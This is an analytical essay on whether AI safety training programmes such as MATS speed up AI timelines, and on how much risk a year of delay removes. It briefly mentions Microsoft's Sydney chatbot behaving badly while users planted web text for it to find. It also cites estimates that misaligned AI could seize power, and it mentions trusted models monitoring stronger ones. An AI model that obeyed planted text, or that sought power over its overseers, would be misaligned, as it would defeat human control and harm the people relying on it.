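The other development was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, or Sydney, which behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. Someone outside Microsoft guessed that the company had trained it without RLHF, which would be evidence that imitation wasn't an adequate substitute for it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly, since even older models without RLHF repeated themselves less. The chatbot could also search the web, and users were planting text for it to find, so it was a weak test of RLHF either way.

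There was a similar argument about Anthropic in 2023. A critic guessed that the company's existence had shortened the timeline by three to five months, mainly because competition had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. The writer being criticized doubted that releasing a product some months early would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount, because well-funded companies would have kept doing research at nearly full speed even if the products had come out later. Delaying ChatGPT but not GPT-4 would have changed little if investors respond to what the best models can do, but much more if they need a certain number of months after the first burst of excitement. The writer guessed that the truth was in between.

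The table converts these guesses into alignment recruits at 311 per year of timeline. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that every lost day comes off the end of the timeline in the running example.

| Cause | Guess | Recruits needed to offset it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Christiano's work, 2017 to 2020 | about 3.3 days | 3 |
| ChatGPT's release, according to Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks | 6 to 24 |
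| ChatGPT's release, according to Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks | 48 to 95 |
| Anthropic's existence, according to the critic | 3 to 5 months | 78 to 130 |

### Whether small gains grow

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI alignment company Conjecture, disputes the assumption that someone else would soon have done the same work. It replies to Christiano that markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete. Few machine learning researchers worked at the cutting edge, and they faced little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, so even an obvious improvement could go unused for a long time. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. A few people around the game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it spread. AI companies then trained models to do it, which made the models significantly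 more capable.

That case supports a larger counterfactual share than Christiano's, at least for some discoveries. Conjecture also argues that small gains early in exponential growth have large effects later. This is true of capability, but the time gained grows only if a discovery also speeds up growth, for instance by attracting money. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 1%, which puts the field about five days ahead. Years later, that 1% is a much larger amount of capability, but the field is still only five days ahead. If the discovery instead makes progress 1% faster for five years, powerful AI arrives about 18 days sooner.

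Conjecture also warns that if every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, the total would soon be large. This is right, and a programme can't avoid the problem by assessing people one at a time. But Christiano's figure of 0.3% is far too high for a typical alignment researcher, because it describes someone who thought he was among the top 100 contributors to AI progress. If each of 600 researchers added that much, together they would add 180%, nearly tripling the speed of the whole field, which is implausible.

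Slower progress later may also offset some acceleration. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, meaning unused potential that lets progress jump once someone exploits it. People would underestimate AI for longer, then invest more abruptly once they noticed. He thought such effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. If they cancel three quarters of it, a four-week acceleration today shortens the timeline by only one week in the end. Conjecture answered that using up an overhang amounts to finding new capabilities sooner, and that nobody knows which capabilities are safe to find.

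### Papers, charts and people who stay away

Research can also speed up AI by informing investors. *measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 post, criticises METR's time-horizon chart for doing this. METR evaluates AI systems, and its chart shows that the tasks AI can complete are getting longer, measured by how long they take people. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the chart as the one exponential curve to bet on. The post argues that other investors probably followed Sequoia, and compares the chart to Moore's law, the forecast of steady progress in chips that chipmakers treated as a target.

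A commenter disagreed because the chart came out in March 2025 and couldn't have affected earlier models. The commenter also argued that AI capabilities follow from computing power and data regardless of the chart. But the chart could still have affected later investment, and the commenter didn't explain where the money for computing power comes from. Neither side gave a number. If the chart raised AI investment by 0.1% for one year, and progress rose in proportion, it sped AI up by about nine hours. Three such charts would take away about as much time as one alignment recruit makes up for. To speed AI up as much as Habryka thinks ChatGPT did, the chart would have to raise investment by 15 to 31% for a year.

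Fear of such effects leads some people to avoid AI work or keep results private. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* calls this individual withdrawal and argues that it sacrifices a lot for a minor slowdown. People who stay away can't do alignment research inside AI companies, and they leave the profession with fewer members who take the risk seriously when governments ask for expert advice. The essay doesn't estimate the slowdown. Suppose 1,000 people stay out of a capabilities field of 30,000 for five years, and progress is proportional to headcount. Their absence would delay transformative AI by about two months, which is equivalent to adding about 50 alignment researchers. On these figures, withdrawal does more harm than good if more than one in twenty of the 1,000 would otherwise have done alignment research.

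A commenter on the essay preferred to decide case by case. Someone with an idea that others must find before they can build powerful AI can keep quiet until they find it, and work privately on its safety implications in the meantime. This avoids the acceleration with little loss to alignment.

### Recruits who go into AI development

People who run training programmes mostly worry about recruits who end up in capabilities work. In the MATS alumni survey, 78% were doing alignment research, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently. A commenter left out the independent researchers, to be strict, and still found only three people in capabilities for every hundred in safety. MATS's longer-term career data are less favourable, with eight alumni employed in safety for each one in capabilities, a ratio that may partly reflect who answered the survey.

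Ryan Kidd's figure of five to ten capabilities researchers per safety scholar is a break-even ratio, at which a programme does neither good nor harm. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five capabilities researchers. He later moved the break-even point to about a hundred capabilities researchers per safety researcher, though he still thought ten wasn't crazy. The change makes him more optimistic, since each safety researcher now makes up for more capabilities researchers. MATS actually produces eight safety researchers per capabilities researcher, which is 800 times better than Kidd's later break-even ratio.

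Kidd's ratios are based on judgement, but we can compare them with a ratio derived from the product model. Suppose an alignment recruit and a capabilities recruit both work for the T years from now until transformative AI, and progress in each field is proportional to headcount. The alignment recruit makes up for the loss of T/N years, where N is the final size of the alignment field. The capabilities recruit shortens the timeline by T/C years, where C is the final size of the capabilities field. The break-even number of capabilities recruits per alignment recruit is therefore C/N.

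The table uses the running example's growing alignment field, in which each recruit offsets about 28 hours of acceleration. The capabilities figures are the two guesses mentioned earlier, with and without growth of 35% a year.

| Capabilities researchers now | Their yearly growth | Time lost per capabilities recruit | Capabilities recruits offset by one alignment recruit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30,000 | 0% | 88 minutes | 19 |
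| 30,000 | 35% | 20 minutes | 86 |
| 100,000 | 0% | 26 minutes | 64 |
| 100,000 | 35% | 6 minutes | 288 |

Kidd's later ratio fits within this range, and the earlier one looks conservative. But both concern typical researchers, and the people who leave alignment for capabilities may be far from typical. Two of the three known cases in the MATS survey worked on pretraining at Anthropic. Christiano guessed that he added 0.3% to AI progress for a time. If such a person did the same for five years, they would shorten the timeline by five and a half days, and it would take nearly five alignment recruits to offset that.

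At eight to one, MATS would still come out ahead even if every capabilities alumnus were that influential. But one alumnus who founds a company and brings AI three months closer would undo the work of about 78 alignment recruits, and a count of job titles would include that alumnus as just one person in capabilities. The placement figures are therefore reassuring, but they don't settle the worry about acceleration.

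### Scoring by the ratio of the two fields

A simpler defence of field-building compares the number of capabilities researchers with the number of safety researchers. One commenter used made-up numbers of 10,000 and 1,000. If MATS adds 500 people to each field, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter thought it was very pessimistic to assume that half of the recruits would go into capabilities.

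This way of scoring is exactly right in the simplest model, where transformative AI arrives after a fixed amount of capabilities work and neither field grows on its own. If AI would otherwise arrive in five years, the 500 capabilities recruits speed up capabilities work by 5% and bring AI 87 days closer. Alignment research still rises by 43%, from 5,000 to about 7,140 researcher-years, and the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers rises by the same percentage.

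The two scores differ when AI progress isn't proportional to headcount. If the 500 capabilities recruits include the founders of a leading company, they might speed AI up by much more than 5%. If they speed it up by more than 50%, the field does less alignment research in total than if nobody had joined either side, even though the ratio of people is still 7:1. A product launch can also shorten timelines by weeks without moving anyone between the fields, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

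Growth also makes time more valuable. If the field of 1,000 safety researchers grows by 21% a year and 500 added recruits don't bring in anyone else, a speed-up of about a fifth, which loses about ten months, is enough to cancel the benefit of adding them.

The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers can also make a programme look worse than it is. Suppose a programme adds 50 people to safety and 1,000 to capabilities, which worsens the ratio from 10:1 to 10.5:1. If a chip shortage limits the speedup from 10% more capabilities researchers to 3%, a safety field that then stays the same size still does about 5,100 researcher-years of work instead of 5,000.

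It also isn't always clear who should count as a safety researcher and who as a capabilities researcher. Another commenter feared that much alignment work makes current models reliable enough to deploy but will fail on much more capable ones. Researchers who do this work would count as safety staff while helping companies move faster. Counting them under capabilities could change MATS's eight-to-one ratio a great deal.

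### Guesses about the whole community

The largest estimates concern the role that people who worried early about AI risk played in founding the leading AI companies. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and a colleague explained why Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, was closing its shared office in Berkeley in early 2023. Habryka wrote that alignment ideas and the communities around them had played a substantial role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". He also thought that talking about AI risk had mostly made people keener to build powerful AI.

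A commenter asked how large the speed-up was, because an earlier conversation had given them the impression that Habryka meant more than a decade. Habryka said a decade would be extreme as an average estimate and put the probability of a speed-up of more than ten years at about 3%. Someone else put the average at around five years and was very angry about it. A member of the team that had revived LessWrong was surprised by such low guesses and had thought people meant 10 to 40 years. This person wouldn't have given up the forum's whole history, including its account of the alignment problem, to get five years back.

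The commenter who asked the question thought the speed-up was under four years, even if the community had caused serious work on general AI to start ten years early. Gamers would still have paid for better graphics chips, and as computing got cheaper, somebody would have persuaded investors to try large models. Developers who started later would have caught up quickly because they would have had better hardware from the beginning. The commenter thought they might also have cared less about safety.

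Most of the gap between estimates of months and decades comes from disagreement about how much those who start later would catch up. A ten-year head start brings AI forward by ten years only if later starters need just as long. They might, if progress depended on a long series of ideas that had to come in order. If it depended mainly on cheap computing, as the commenter believed, most of the head start would disappear. Habryka's doubt about decade-long estimates suggests that he too expected much catching up, though he gives single events more weight than Christiano does.

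*the counterfactual quiet agi timeline* argues that people who blame the community for starting the AI race tend to assume AI companies would have cared about safety anyway. It describes an imagined history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky never spoke to Nick Bostrom, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind or Sam Altman of OpenAI. Removing the early companies from history would remove both the acceleration and their interest in safety.

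*What just happened?* is more critical and traces how the idea of alignment research shifted towards boosting capabilities at the same three companies. Critics are still naming new causes of acceleration, such as METR's chart in 2026, without saying how many days each contributed. The estimates in years remain quick guesses from forum discussions, given without calculations.

Even a good estimate of past acceleration would be a poor guide to the next recruit's effect. One commenter argued that safety-minded people had an outsized effect when almost nobody else took general AI seriously, and that this effect has shrunk now that AI companies and many researchers do. A critic replied that most of those researchers are following fashion, and that people who think independently about advanced AI still work out what to build next. The critic added that Anthropic caught up with its older rivals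 partly because its staff took ideas like self-improving AI more seriously. If the critic is right, a programme that selects people who think hard about powerful AI is also selecting those who could speed it up most.

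## The risk removed by a year of delay

A lost day matters because people could have used it to reduce existential risk. Two quantities are easy to confuse here because both are measured as risk per year of delay. The risk removed is a forecast of how much safer the world becomes if transformative AI arrives a year later. The risk accepted is how much extra danger someone would tolerate to avoid the wait, which depends largely on their values. Someone who expects a year of delay to remove one percentage point of risk, and would accept only a tenth of a point to avoid waiting, should want the delay.

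### One point a year

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), Stephen McAleese, whose headcount the running example uses, estimated how much risk a year of delay removes. He started with the chance of catastrophe if someone built superintelligence immediately. He thought it could be 90% or higher with no alignment work at all. Toby Ord had put the risk from AI this century at 10%, but that figure assumes that humanity first makes a serious effort to reduce it. People had done only a little alignment work by 2022, so McAleese chose a number in between, 50%.

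McAleese then guessed that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, which is equivalent to guessing that alignment would take about 50 years to solve. The decline could slow as researchers use up the easiest discoveries. It could also speed up, because the field is growing and the systems available for experiments increasingly resemble the ones that will matter. He assumed that these effects roughly cancel, so the risk falls in a straight line.

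He called both numbers very uncertain but thought being right within a factor of ten was enough, since existential risks differ from each other by far more than that.

The line runs over calendar years, and McAleese gave no formula for how an added researcher changes it. The rule that each doubling of research removes 5% of the remaining risk can supply one. In the running example with growth, an extra year at the end adds about 1,556 researcher-years to roughly 5,000. That is 0.39 of a doubling, which removes about 2% of the remaining risk. If that risk is 50%, the year removes about one percentage point, the same as McAleese's figure. Both are guesses, so their agreement isn't much evidence for either.

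### What builds up during the wait

A superintelligence that worked as intended could protect humanity from other dangers, so waiting for it leaves humanity exposed to them for longer. To estimate the risk from waiting, McAleese used Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from staying in a vulnerable condition and accumulates over time, so a century with nuclear arsenals is about twice as dangerous as half a century. A step risk comes with a transition, such as the arrival of a dangerous technology, and doesn't accumulate in this way. Superintelligence is a step risk because the danger is concentrated around its creation.

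The table gives the chance of an existential catastrophe per century from each source. McAleese took the figures from Ord's book *The Precipice*.

| Source | Type | Chance per century |
|---|---|---:|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural risks | State | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | State | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | State | 1 in 1,000 |
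| Engineered pandemics | Step | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | Step | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | Step | 1 in 50 |
| Unaligned AI | Step | 1 in 10 |

The state risks add up to about 0.003% a year. McAleese estimated that a year of alignment research removes about one percentage point of risk, roughly 300 times as much. He concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk. By these figures, the delay would add about 3%. Even if his estimate for alignment research is ten times too high, a year of delay would still remove more risk than it adds.

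The step risks are harder to dismiss. Excluding AI, they total about 8% a century, nearly as much as the risk from AI. If superintelligence comes first and works, it could help humanity through the arrival of other technologies, such as synthetic biology. If it comes last, humanity has to survive the other step risks without its help and then still face the risk from AI. McAleese therefore thought faster AI might reduce total risk if the other step risks were larger than AI risk, or growing.

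But to decide whether to wait one more year, we need to know how much of the 8% falls in that year, not just the total for the century. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, a year accounts for about 0.08 points, a twelfth of what McAleese expects research to remove. If it all falls within one decade, each of those years accounts for about 0.8 points, and the risk from waiting nearly equals the risk removed. In that case, an estimate accurate only to a factor of ten can't show which is larger.

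McAleese preferred slowing all the dangerous technologies together, which would gain time for alignment without making the world face the other step risks before AI. He acknowledged that this takes a lot of coordination.

### Estimates from 2025

*Winning the power to lose* (Katja Grace, 2025) argues that people who want to speed up AI and people who want to slow it down are mostly on the same side, since everyone benefits from a good future and from staying alive. The comments under the post include several newer estimates of both quantities.

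Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the chance that misaligned AI seizes a large share of power at about 30%. He thought a well-timed two-year pause would cut this by a third to a half, which is 10 to 15 percentage points, or 5 to 7.5 for each year of delay. The pause would come when AI systems can do all the work relevant to safety but aren't yet far beyond human ability, so the figure doesn't apply to an arbitrary year.

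Matthew Barnett, who described himself as leaning accelerationist, gave a 4% chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years. He doubted that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce that risk. In his view, safety research depends on feedback from building AI and using it in the real world, and a pause would interrupt that feedback. If he is right, a year of delay removes close to zero risk, even if the total risk is high. Greenblatt's pause would partly answer this objection because it would stop only advances in general capability and let practical use continue.

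Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025) compares scenarios with different amounts of political will. His estimates of takeover risk range from 7%, if strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, to 75%, if almost nobody makes an effort. The 68-percentage-point gap averages 6.8 points per year over the ten years. The extra time doesn't explain the whole gap, however, because the safest scenario also has far more investment in safety and a slower, more controlled approach to powerful AI.

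### How much risk people would accept

Barnett also disputed Grace's claim that everyone is on the same side. He argued that people may agree on every forecast and still disagree about how bad it would be to delay medical advances that could save their ageing parents and billions of others.

Another commenter, Logan Riggs, turned this concern into a rule. About 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if powerful AI would end most of those deaths, a year's delay is worth it only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Michael Dickens pointed out that this rule works only for someone who doesn't care about people not yet born, and Riggs agreed that counting them would drastically lower the threshold. The threshold also depends on which living people someone cares about. Riggs estimated that a person who cares mostly about their young children should accept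 a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, or possibly 0.02, because children rarely die.

Greenblatt's own figure was 0.1% of existential risk per year of delay. Oliver Habryka found this surprisingly high. He said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly took a 0.1% chance of extinction to get artificial general intelligence a year sooner, and guessed that society would endorse something closer to 0.01%. Greenblatt replied that if the deaths during the delay were its only downside, he would accept only 0.002%.

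Greenblatt's larger figure is 50 times the smaller one because it includes the chance that a war, a pandemic or some other shock disrupts a careful, government-backed effort during the delay. Developers would then build powerful AI under worse conditions. He guessed that such a shock has about a 1% chance of happening each year and a substantial chance of greatly raising the risk if it does. If it raised the risk by ten percentage points on average (a number chosen here for illustration), it would add 0.1 points a year, which is nearly all of the larger figure.

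So most of Greenblatt's 0.1% is a forecast of what may go wrong during the wait rather than a judgement about values. If an estimate of the benefit of a year already subtracts outside shocks, the right figure to compare it with is 0.002%, because using 0.1% would count the shocks twice.

The smaller figure, 0.002%, reflects Greenblatt's values. He put yearly deaths at about 0.7% of the population. If he would accept that much existential risk to prevent them, he treats an existential catastrophe as about 350 times as bad as the death of everyone now alive. Habryka accepted the 0.1% figure once he understood that it included shocks. When both leave shocks out, Greenblatt would accept only a fifth of the risk that Habryka thinks society would accept.

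Barnett thought the common-sense figure was closer to 1%. He pointed out that societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, run up public debt and are having fewer children, which suggests they care mainly about people alive today. Greenblatt answered that people don't seem to care very much about deaths from old age either. He started instead from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25% a year, and halved it because people care more about children, which gives roughly 0.1%. This estimate has nothing to do with shocks, so its match with his earlier figure is a coincidence. Barnett replied that much ordinary medicine already aims to keep older people alive, and Greenblatt partly conceded the point.

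Habryka has also objected to the 1% rule, arguing that a society that kept applying it would probably destroy itself within a century. A 1% risk every year for 100 years adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe. Greenblatt replied that society wouldn't face the choice every year, because once aligned AI exists there is no further delay to avoid.

### When to stop waiting

A simple model connects the risk removed with the costs of waiting. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if humanity deploys superintelligence now, f the amount by which r falls over the next year, and b the yearly background risk from everything else. Assume that a superintelligence that works ends the background risk for good. Deploying now then succeeds with probability 1 − r. Waiting a year succeeds with probability (1 − b) × (1 − r + f), because humanity first has to survive the year. When b is small, waiting is better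 if

f > b × (1 − r)

In words, humanity should wait as long as another year reduces deployment risk by more than it adds in background risk. The factor 1 − r accounts for the fact that a background catastrophe destroys a good future only if the future would otherwise have been good.

Suppose deployment risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and background risk is 0.1% a year. (Ord's state and step risks, excluding AI and spread evenly over the century, come to about 0.09% a year.) The first year of waiting removes five percentage points of risk and adds 0.05 points. Each further year removes less, because there is less deployment risk left to reduce. After about 37 years, deployment risk is about 1%, and another year of waiting would add as much risk as it removes. Waiting that long raises the overall chance of success from 50% to about 95%, even though the background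 risk accumulates to nearly 4%.

The rule does not test whether the remaining risk is acceptable in itself. If research stopped making deployment safer, the rule would favor deploying at once, even at a 50% risk, because a constant background risk eventually destroys humanity anyway. It also covers only the next year, so it can favor ending the delay just before a breakthrough. The result also depends on who applies it. A government that cares mainly about its own survival, and sees a 1% chance each year that an enemy will destroy it, would deploy at a risk of about 9%.

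The model leaves out people who die during the wait. Readers who want to count them can replace the right-hand side with the total risk they would accept to avoid a year's delay. The table shows the result when deployment risk falls by a tenth each year. The waiting times are illustrative.

| Risk accepted per year of delay | Deployment risk at which waiting ends | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Wait if the risk starts at 5% |
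|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% (Riggs) | 10% | 15 years | None |
| 0.1% (Greenblatt, with shocks) | 1% | 37 years | 15 years |
| 0.01% (Habryka's guess for society) | 0.1% | 59 years | 37 years |
| 0.002% (Greenblatt, without shocks) | 0.02% | 74 years | 52 years |

Setting the threshold for further delay at a 0.1% reduction in risk per year means deploying when the remaining risk is about 1%. Greenblatt has warned against confusing the yearly threshold with the final risk, saying that the final risk might be more than ten times higher.

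At a starting risk of 50%, a year of delay removes five percentage points of risk. That is more risk than anyone in the table would accept to avoid the delay, so their disagreement about values doesn't affect whether to wait next year. Barnett could still object, but only by disputing the five-point estimate.

### Starting at 5% instead of 50%

If the starting risk is 5% and still falls by a tenth each year, the first year of delay removes only half a percentage point. Under Riggs's rule, it is then better to go ahead, but under the other three it is still better to wait. Waiting also gains much less. With a background risk of 0.1%, waiting for the best moment raises the chance of success from 95% to about 97.5%.

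Under McAleese's straight-line model, the benefit and harm of waiting are closer. If alignment still takes 50 years to solve, a starting risk of 5% falls by 0.1 points a year, a tenth of the earlier rate. Ord's other risks add about 0.08 points a year, so waiting removes only slightly more risk than it adds. But someone might put the risk at 5% because they think alignment is easier and will take five years to solve. In that case, each year of delay still removes a full point, as in McAleese's original model, until the five years are up. Estimating the benefit of a year's delay therefore requires both the starting risk and the rate at which it would fall.

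The 5% also may not be a starting risk. McAleese cites a survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. The experts were forecasting what will happen, presumably after more safety work, and might have given a higher number for a superintelligence built tomorrow.

The level of risk from AI also affects the exchange rate when waiting carries background risk. Without background risk, a year in the running example with growth was worth 311 added researchers at any level of risk from AI. Background risk reduces the value of the year but not that of the researchers. The table uses the rule of 5% per doubling and a background risk of 0.1% a year. Because the exchange rate describes small changes, the table gives the yearly rate at which research removes risk as the extra time begins. That is slightly more than a whole extra year would remove, because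 returns diminish during the year. The table leaves out deaths during the wait and any gains from time that don't come through research.

| Remaining risk from AI | Points per year removed by research, at the start of the extra time | Points per year added by background risk | Added researchers worth one year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.15 | 0.05 | 298 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.08 | 257 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.09 | 189 |
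| 5% | 0.11 | 0.095 | 54 |

Suppose a training programme adds ten researchers and brings transformative AI 30 days closer. If the remaining risk is 50%, the programme must add about 24 researchers to break even, so it does harm. If the remaining risk is 5%, it needs only four or five and does good. Below about 4%, extra time adds more risk than it removes, so the programme would be worthwhile even if it added no researchers. These reversals depend on the step risks. If the only background danger is McAleese's 0.003% a year of state risk, a year is still worth about 303 researchers when the remaining risk is 5%.

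## What extra time buys besides research

When AI development speeds up, legislators, diplomats and security engineers lose as much time as alignment researchers do. The rate of 311 added researchers per year of timeline leaves out these other groups. It also leaves out the harm a longer wait can do, including background risk.

To include these effects, write the value of a year as v + b. Here v is the value of the year's research and b is the value of everything else, which may be positive or negative. (In the rule for when to stop waiting, b stood for background risk alone.) If a recruit contributes only research, the exchange rate in the running example becomes

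E = 311 × (1 + b/v)

The table applies this to a programme that brings transformative AI 30 days closer.

| b, compared with the year's research value | Added researchers worth one year | Recruits needed to offset 30 lost days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plus half | 467 | 38 |
| Zero | 311 | 26 |
| Minus half | 156 | 13 |
| Minus the whole | 0 | 0 |
| Minus one and a half times | −156 | None, since losing the days does good |

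As with the enthusiast and the sceptic, the same b raises the exchange rate more when research removes less risk. If better laws would remove 0.115 percentage points of risk in a year, the exchange rate is 342 when the remaining risk is 50% and research removes 1.15 points. It rises to 467 when the remaining risk is 10% and research removes 0.23 points.

### Laws with start dates

Legislation is the easiest case to work through because laws have start dates. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large developers of the most advanced AI models. Registration is already open, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

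Illinois's governor signed a similar law in July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the yearly independent audits don't start until January 2028. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that legislators had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 while the bill was in the legislature, but the signed law applies the later date only to the audits and some other duties.

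The US Congress is further behind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest of three current proposals. In early December 2026 the act was still a discussion draft, with one Republican among its three sponsors. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous releases. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

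The next table shows which rules would be in force if transformative AI arrived at the end of each year. It assumes, for illustration, that the president signs the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027.

| Rule | Start | December 2027 | December 2028 | December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois's audits | January 2028 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act | January 2029 | No | No | Yes |

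On a timeline this short, a one-year difference determines whether a rule exists before transformative AI arrives. In the running example, transformative AI arrives in December 2031, so all three rules would exist even if it arrived a year earlier, but regulators would have one less year of practice.

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, however, so suppose it is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years. An extra year then makes it ten percentage points more likely that Illinois's audits start before the AI arrives. If the audits would remove one percentage point of risk (an invented figure), the extra year lowers risk by an average of 0.1 points through the audits alone. That is nearly half of what a year of research removes in the running example at 10% remaining risk.

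One point may be too high. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must evaluate compliance with the act and assess internal controls. A company could comply faithfully with a poor safety plan. Rules can also become outdated before they take effect. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the state laws, favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

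Some laws could delay transformative AI further. The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. If an extra year allowed that power to take effect before transformative AI arrived, CAISI might use it to add more years.

### Agreements and preparation

Governments might also use the time to reach an agreement with each other. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, illustrated the possible benefit in a March 2026 essay on restraining AI development. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If it expects its rival to rush, it has reason to rush too. But if it expects its rival to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and the extra influence it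 would gain over the world that follows may well not justify that. Both countries can therefore want to hold back if each believes the other will.

With these figures, an extra year that made such an agreement one percentage point more likely would remove 0.4 percentage points of risk. That is about a third of what research removes in a year when the remaining risk is 50%. But Carlsmith expects political will to grow as AI visibly changes the world, so a year in which AI hardly advances might do little to bring governments closer to agreement.

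Extra time also allows practical preparation. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note on which AI timelines people should prepare for, predicts that a later AI transition would benefit from more progress in cybersecurity and other fields. Developers can also use weaker AI models they trust to monitor stronger ones and protect critical systems against attack, but this works less well if capabilities rise too quickly.

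Governments and the public would also have more time to get used to AI. Officials could learn to make better decisions with it, and people could use it to check claims or find policies that suit both sides of a dispute. But the same systems can spread misinformation and help people make biological weapons as well as defences against them. Forethought weakly believes that wider use would do more good than harm.

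### The Forethought estimate

Forethought also tried to estimate the timeline's net effect on how good the future will be, assuming that AI doesn't take over. It estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if that happens around 2027, and 55 to 90% more than if it happens around 2045. So b would be positive at first and negative later.

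For each date, two Forethought researchers, Mia and Will, each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them together. Each probability is conditional on humanity having avoided the failures in the rows above it. The table lists Mia's figure first and Will's second.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
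| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or cooperation | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| All four | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. The last kind of failure includes societies fixing their values too early, or groups with different values failing to make deals that would benefit them all.

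The last row multiplies the listed inputs. Mia's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.157, which makes 2035 about 75% better than 2045. Forethought gives her 2045 result as 0.14 and bases its 90% figure on that.

Mia explained the first row in the most detail. If the United States gains a decisive lead in AI, Mia puts the risk of a coup there at 22% for 2027, 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045. This estimate falls because the world would be better prepared later and AI progress would probably be slower. But over the same years, the chance that China gains the decisive lead rises from 10% to 30% and then 50%, and Mia thinks about half of those cases would end in extreme concentration of power. Multiplying each risk by the country's chance of leading gives an American risk that falls from about 19% in 2027 to 2.5% in 2045, and a Chinese risk that rises from 5% to 25%.

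Nearly all of the gain between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows on values and reflection. The first row improves by only about 5% for Mia and 8% for Will, and the second gets slightly worse because a longer wait leaves more time for a war or an engineered pandemic. Mia calls the numbers in the values and reflection rows "illegible guesses", and Will is particularly unsure about reflection.

Forethought's researchers also doubt the overall result. They had expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, but changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much China's chances of leading would grow. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Their main point is that people should consider how good the future would be as well as how likely an AI takeover is.

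If these guesses are right, the future gains an average of about 3 to 6% in value per year over the eight years before 2035. With a remaining risk of 50%, a year of research raises the chance of a good future from 50% to about 51.15%, a relative gain of 2.3%. On these figures, b is larger than v, and a year in the running example is worth between about 760 and 1,070 added researchers. Using only the first two rows of the table lowers this to between 380 and 415. After 2035, the future loses about 5% of its value each year in the full estimate, so an extra year would do net harm if research still added only 2.3%.

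Using the estimate this way also overstates b, which could be negative. The estimate compares worlds where AI research is automated early with worlds where it is automated late. One reason automation might come late is that AI is hard to improve, which would also make later progress slower and easier to manage. Delaying AI by a year doesn't make it harder to improve, so an extra year would bring only some of the gains in Forethought's comparison, while China could still use the year to catch up.

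### How restraint can backfire

The value of a year also depends on how people gain it. Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI development but describes several ways they could do more harm than good, such as by causing democracies to lose their lead to authoritarian states. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but automated research could speed up progress again.

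International restraint could also concentrate power. A national regulator can approve AI systems without building any, as aviation authorities do with aircraft, but rival countries would struggle to find a neutral regulator. To prove that its next model is safe, the United States might have to show its methods to inspectors who could pass them to China. Countries could avoid this by merging their work into one project, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Either way, fewer people would control the most powerful AI. Checking that nobody is secretly improving algorithms might also require dangerous surveillance.

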